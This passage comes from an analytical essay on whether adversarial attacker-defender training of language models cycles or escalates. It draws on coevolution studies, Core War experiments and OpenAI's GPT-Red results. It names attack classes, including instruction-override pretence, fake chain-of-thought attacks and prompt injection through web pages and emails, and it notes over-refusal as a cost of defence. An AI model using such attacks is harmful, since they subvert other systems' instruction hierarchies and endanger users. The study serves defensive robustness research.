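Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken the tartan as a sign of cycling.

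Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. In their simplest version, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands that became obvious after image processing. Irregular cycling and random drift, in which strategies change by chance, both produced tartan patterns. They therefore recommend a second, task-specific record, such as marking each generation in which the best player in one population mostly plays paper or the best player in the other mostly plays rock.

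For language models, the equivalent is a record of how often each class of attack appears and succeeds at each checkpoint. If role-play attacks decline after defenders learn to stop them, and return after defenders lose that ability, the record shows the cycle directly. Without such a sequence, an irregular pattern in the cross-play table may be drift.

Cross-play is also limited because all its players come from the same run. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against new ones). Cross-play between saved models can establish historical progress, but establishing global progress requires opponents from outside the run. Simione and Nolfi also report that competitive coevolution experiments most often produce cycles in which players repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies.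 Cycling is therefore a serious possibility in attacker-defender training until a test rules it out.

### Where cycles should be worst

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that the amount of cycling depends on the players' skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at both ends because terrible strategies lose to nearly all others and excellent ones beat or tie nearly all others. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in circles. They found this shape in nine real games.

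They also prove that the middle can be very large. If each player can send the other n bits of information before the result is settled, there are about 2ⁿ strategies that can beat one another in any pattern, including a single long cycle. The players can use their early moves to identify each other's strategies, then win or lose as the pattern requires. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. People trying to win would hardly ever play these strategies, but a learning algorithm may move from one to another.

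This proof has little bearing on a game with one prompt and one answer, because the attacker commits to its prompt before the defender can send anything. Such cycles are possible, however, in conversations with many turns.

A defender that identifies each attack before choosing a guard is a closer parallel to the narrow tip of the spinning top, because nothing is left to drive a cycle. If training gets defenders close to that ideal, cycling should be worst partway through training and then fade.

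Czarnecki and colleagues also work out how many past opponents a learner needs to remember. In their simplified model, a game consists of layers. Every strategy beats all those in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a fixed number of opponents and replaces one each time it finds a strategy that beats them all. This is guaranteed to move the learner up the layers if it can store at least as many opponents as there are strategies in the lowest layer it still occupies.

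For example, if the bottom layer is rock, paper and scissors, a learner that trains against only its latest opponent can cycle through the three forever. If it trains against all three, it can beat them all only with a strategy from a higher layer. Wider layers require storing more opponents, so a store that is large enough late in training may be too small midway through.

### An early test on language models

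In *Red Teaming Game*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained 3-billion-parameter attackers and defenders on three-round conversations. The first prompt in each conversation came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. The method is based on double oracle, which already fills in a cross-play table, so the test required no extra experiment. The table gives approximate attack success in the second and third rounds.

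| | Untrained defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained attacker** | 40% | Near 0% |
| **Final attacker** | 70% | 10% |

Each side improved against an unchanged opponent. Between these extremes, attack success generally rose with later attackers and fell with later defenders. This matches the pattern of the escalating run, except that the defenders gained more than the attackers.

Ma and colleagues also measured exploitability, the two sides' combined gain from switching strategies. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, in units of a toxicity score that is positive for harmful answers. These figures are lower bounds because the search for better strategies was approximate.

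Training against a single fixed opponent produced much narrower skills. A defender trained this way had an average toxicity of −9.65 against a fixed attacker, but +7.43 against a population-trained attacker. An attacker trained this way scored +10.02 against a fixed defender, but −6.90 against a population-trained one. The cycling run has the same kind of reversal, in that success against one opponent doesn't predict success against another. However, four pairings can't show whether a cycle exists.

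Ma and colleagues go further and say that their game is shaped like a spinning top. Their evidence is that the variance of the payoffs first increased and then decreased during training. But pure escalation could produce the same pattern, since payoffs would spread out as some models became stronger than others, then bunch together once most defenders stopped nearly every attack. Splitting the payoff table into ratings and remainders would have been a more direct test.

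### Programs that evolve to crash each other

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, counted cycles directly, although their players were short programs, not language models. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which they share the memory of a simulated computer and each tries to crash the others while it keeps running. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote new warriors and altered existing ones, and the simulator determined which survived.

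In each round, Kumar and colleagues evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, which stayed fixed. They varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. They did 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written program.

A cycle here is a set of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one, the total number of cycles fell by 77%. This relative figure doesn't show how common cycles were to begin with. (If every match were a coin toss, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle.) But the drop is good evidence that stored opponents suppress cycling, because only the length of the history changed.

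To measure global progress, Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. The share they could beat or tie rose over the rounds for every length of history, even when warriors faced only the latest champion. Even the runs with the most cycles made progress, as in the mixed table, so cycling doesn't necessarily stop escalation, though it wastes effort.

Evolving a warrior against one fixed program worked less well. Kumar and colleagues did this separately for 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of those programs, but the average warrior could beat or tie only 27.9%.

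Over the rounds, champions from different runs also developed increasingly similar records against the human-written programs, while their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits by different genetic routes. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

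Change also slowed within each run. Some of that slowing was automatic, because the set of opponents kept growing and each new champion changed it less. Similarly, a developer who keeps adding old attackers to the training mix should expect the defender to change less over time, whether or not it is near an equilibrium.

These results don't carry over directly to training a model's weights. GPT-4.1 mini was not trained during the experiment, and each warrior was a separate program, so changing one left the others intact. In a network, an update that improves one response can damage another. Warriors also have no harmless users to serve, so they have no equivalent of over-refusal. The experiment shows that remembering old opponents helps when a player that can handle all of them exists and the search can find it. A defender's weights might not be able to hold all the necessary defences without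 making the model less useful.

### GPT-Red's attackers across checkpoints

Wallace and colleagues' July 2026 paper on GPT-Red provides the best evidence from a large language model. They first studied training in smaller controlled runs, where the attacker tried to make the defender disobey an instruction from a more trusted source.

Attack success during these runs repeatedly fell as the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved on to another. The attacks progressed from simple ones, such as pretending to override the system's instructions, to more complex ones, including fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning. This suggests escalation, but a sequence of new attacks could also be the first part of a cycle.

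A cycle among the attackers is unlikely because, in cross-play, later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" against all the saved defenders, old and new. In the cycling run, by contrast, Attacker 3 does far worse than Attacker 1 against Defender 1.

The result is less informative about the defenders because the attacker can try attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting one. An attacker with a large repertoire could therefore beat every saved defender by finding whatever works on each. Later attackers would then look better against all the defenders even if the defenders were losing old defences and relearning them. To rule this out, researchers would need to save the attacks themselves and replay them against later defenders, class by class. Wallace and colleagues describe the order in which attacks appeared, but don't publish success rates for each class over time.

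Wallace and colleagues' other evidence on defenders is encouraging. In the controlled runs, resistance to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily. They also compared three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and one that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports the prediction that an adapting opponent keeps up useful pressure after a fixed one has stopped.

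### One defender or many

Early versions of GPT-Red's training used a single defender, and the attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attack. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also prone to collapse. They did well against that defender but worse against others.

Wallace and colleagues' remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks. No single attack then works against all of them, so the attacker has to look for each defender's weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

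Such an attack has a large remainder in the split because its success depends on which defender it is used against. The attacker that finds it can still have a high rating, since the ability to find weaknesses is useful against every defender. Individual attacks can therefore be as specialised as parasites in the matching-alleles model while the attacker that writes them improves in general. A study that replays fixed attacks might find cycling where a study of attackers finds escalation, and both could be right.

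### Robustness from one release to the next

Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. GPT-5.6, the newest model in the paper, trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself. The table shows how well GPT-5.6 resisted several kinds of prompt injection.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
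| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks written by people for the 2025 competition | Resisted all of them, after a check by hand |

GPT-Red's success in the competition scenarios fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against earlier models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the older ones. Both results fit escalation and give no sign that newer models had lost old defences.

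However, successive releases differ in much more than their training against attacks. GPT-5.6 is also more capable than GPT-5.1, and may be better at detecting instructions in a web page that it shouldn't follow. The controlled runs are better evidence that a learning attacker causes robustness, although they used a smaller model and a narrower task.

The figure of under 4% also depends on the attacker. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a stricter test. On the other hand, the test left out the additional safeguards around a deployed model, which would make real attacks harder.

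### What kept the cycles down?

The evolutionary model predicts cycles when a defence against one attack weakens the defence against another, and escalation when resistance is general and has few drawbacks. Cross-play tests have mostly shown escalation so far. This could be because the defences involve no such trade-offs, or because training methods are suppressing a cycle. Developers would like to know which, because a suppressed cycle could return when the methods change.

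The clearest evidence is for stored opponents, and it comes from *Digital Red Queen*. But the hall-of-fame calculation showed that stored opponents only slow the cycle in the two-attack game, because no guard there is good against both attacks. In Core War, these opponents had a large effect, and the warriors did increasingly well against unfamiliar programs. Together, these results suggest that general strategies were available and that old opponents helped the search find them.

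Averaging has much weaker support. The AdvGame experiment didn't measure cycling, and *Digital Red Queen* eliminated most of its cycles without averaging anything.

Generalisation is the most plausible explanation for GPT-Red's results. Wallace and colleagues describe a single learning defender in their controlled runs. If they kept no older defenders to train against, stored opponents can't explain why later attackers did better against every checkpoint. The attackers seem to have learned a general skill, and defenders can learn a general rule too. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source, so that text from a web page or an email has less authority than instructions from the user or developer. A defender that follows this rule can resist many kinds of injection without becoming much less useful, which is similar to general resistance in biology that doesn't reduce fitness.

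Jailbreaks may behave differently from prompt injections. No rule about sources can separate a harmful request from a harmless one when both come from the user, so better resistance is more likely to cause over-refusal. In host-parasite models, this kind of drawback to resistance brings cycling back. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so its success on jailbreaks is weaker evidence about what equally long attacker-defender training on them would produce.

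A direct experiment would train the same attacker and defender in four ways, using the same amount of computation each time: with stored opponents, with averaged weights, with both and with neither. Researchers would then run cross-play and compare the cyclic share of each table. They would use the ordinary checkpoints, since averaging could hide a cycle in the underlying models. If even the version with neither shows little cycling, generalisation is probably responsible. Repeating the experiment with a larger penalty for over-refusal would test whether cycles appear once resistance has a greater downside. With 20 checkpoints on each side and 100 attempts per pairing, each table would take 40,000 exchanges, which is feasible for small models.
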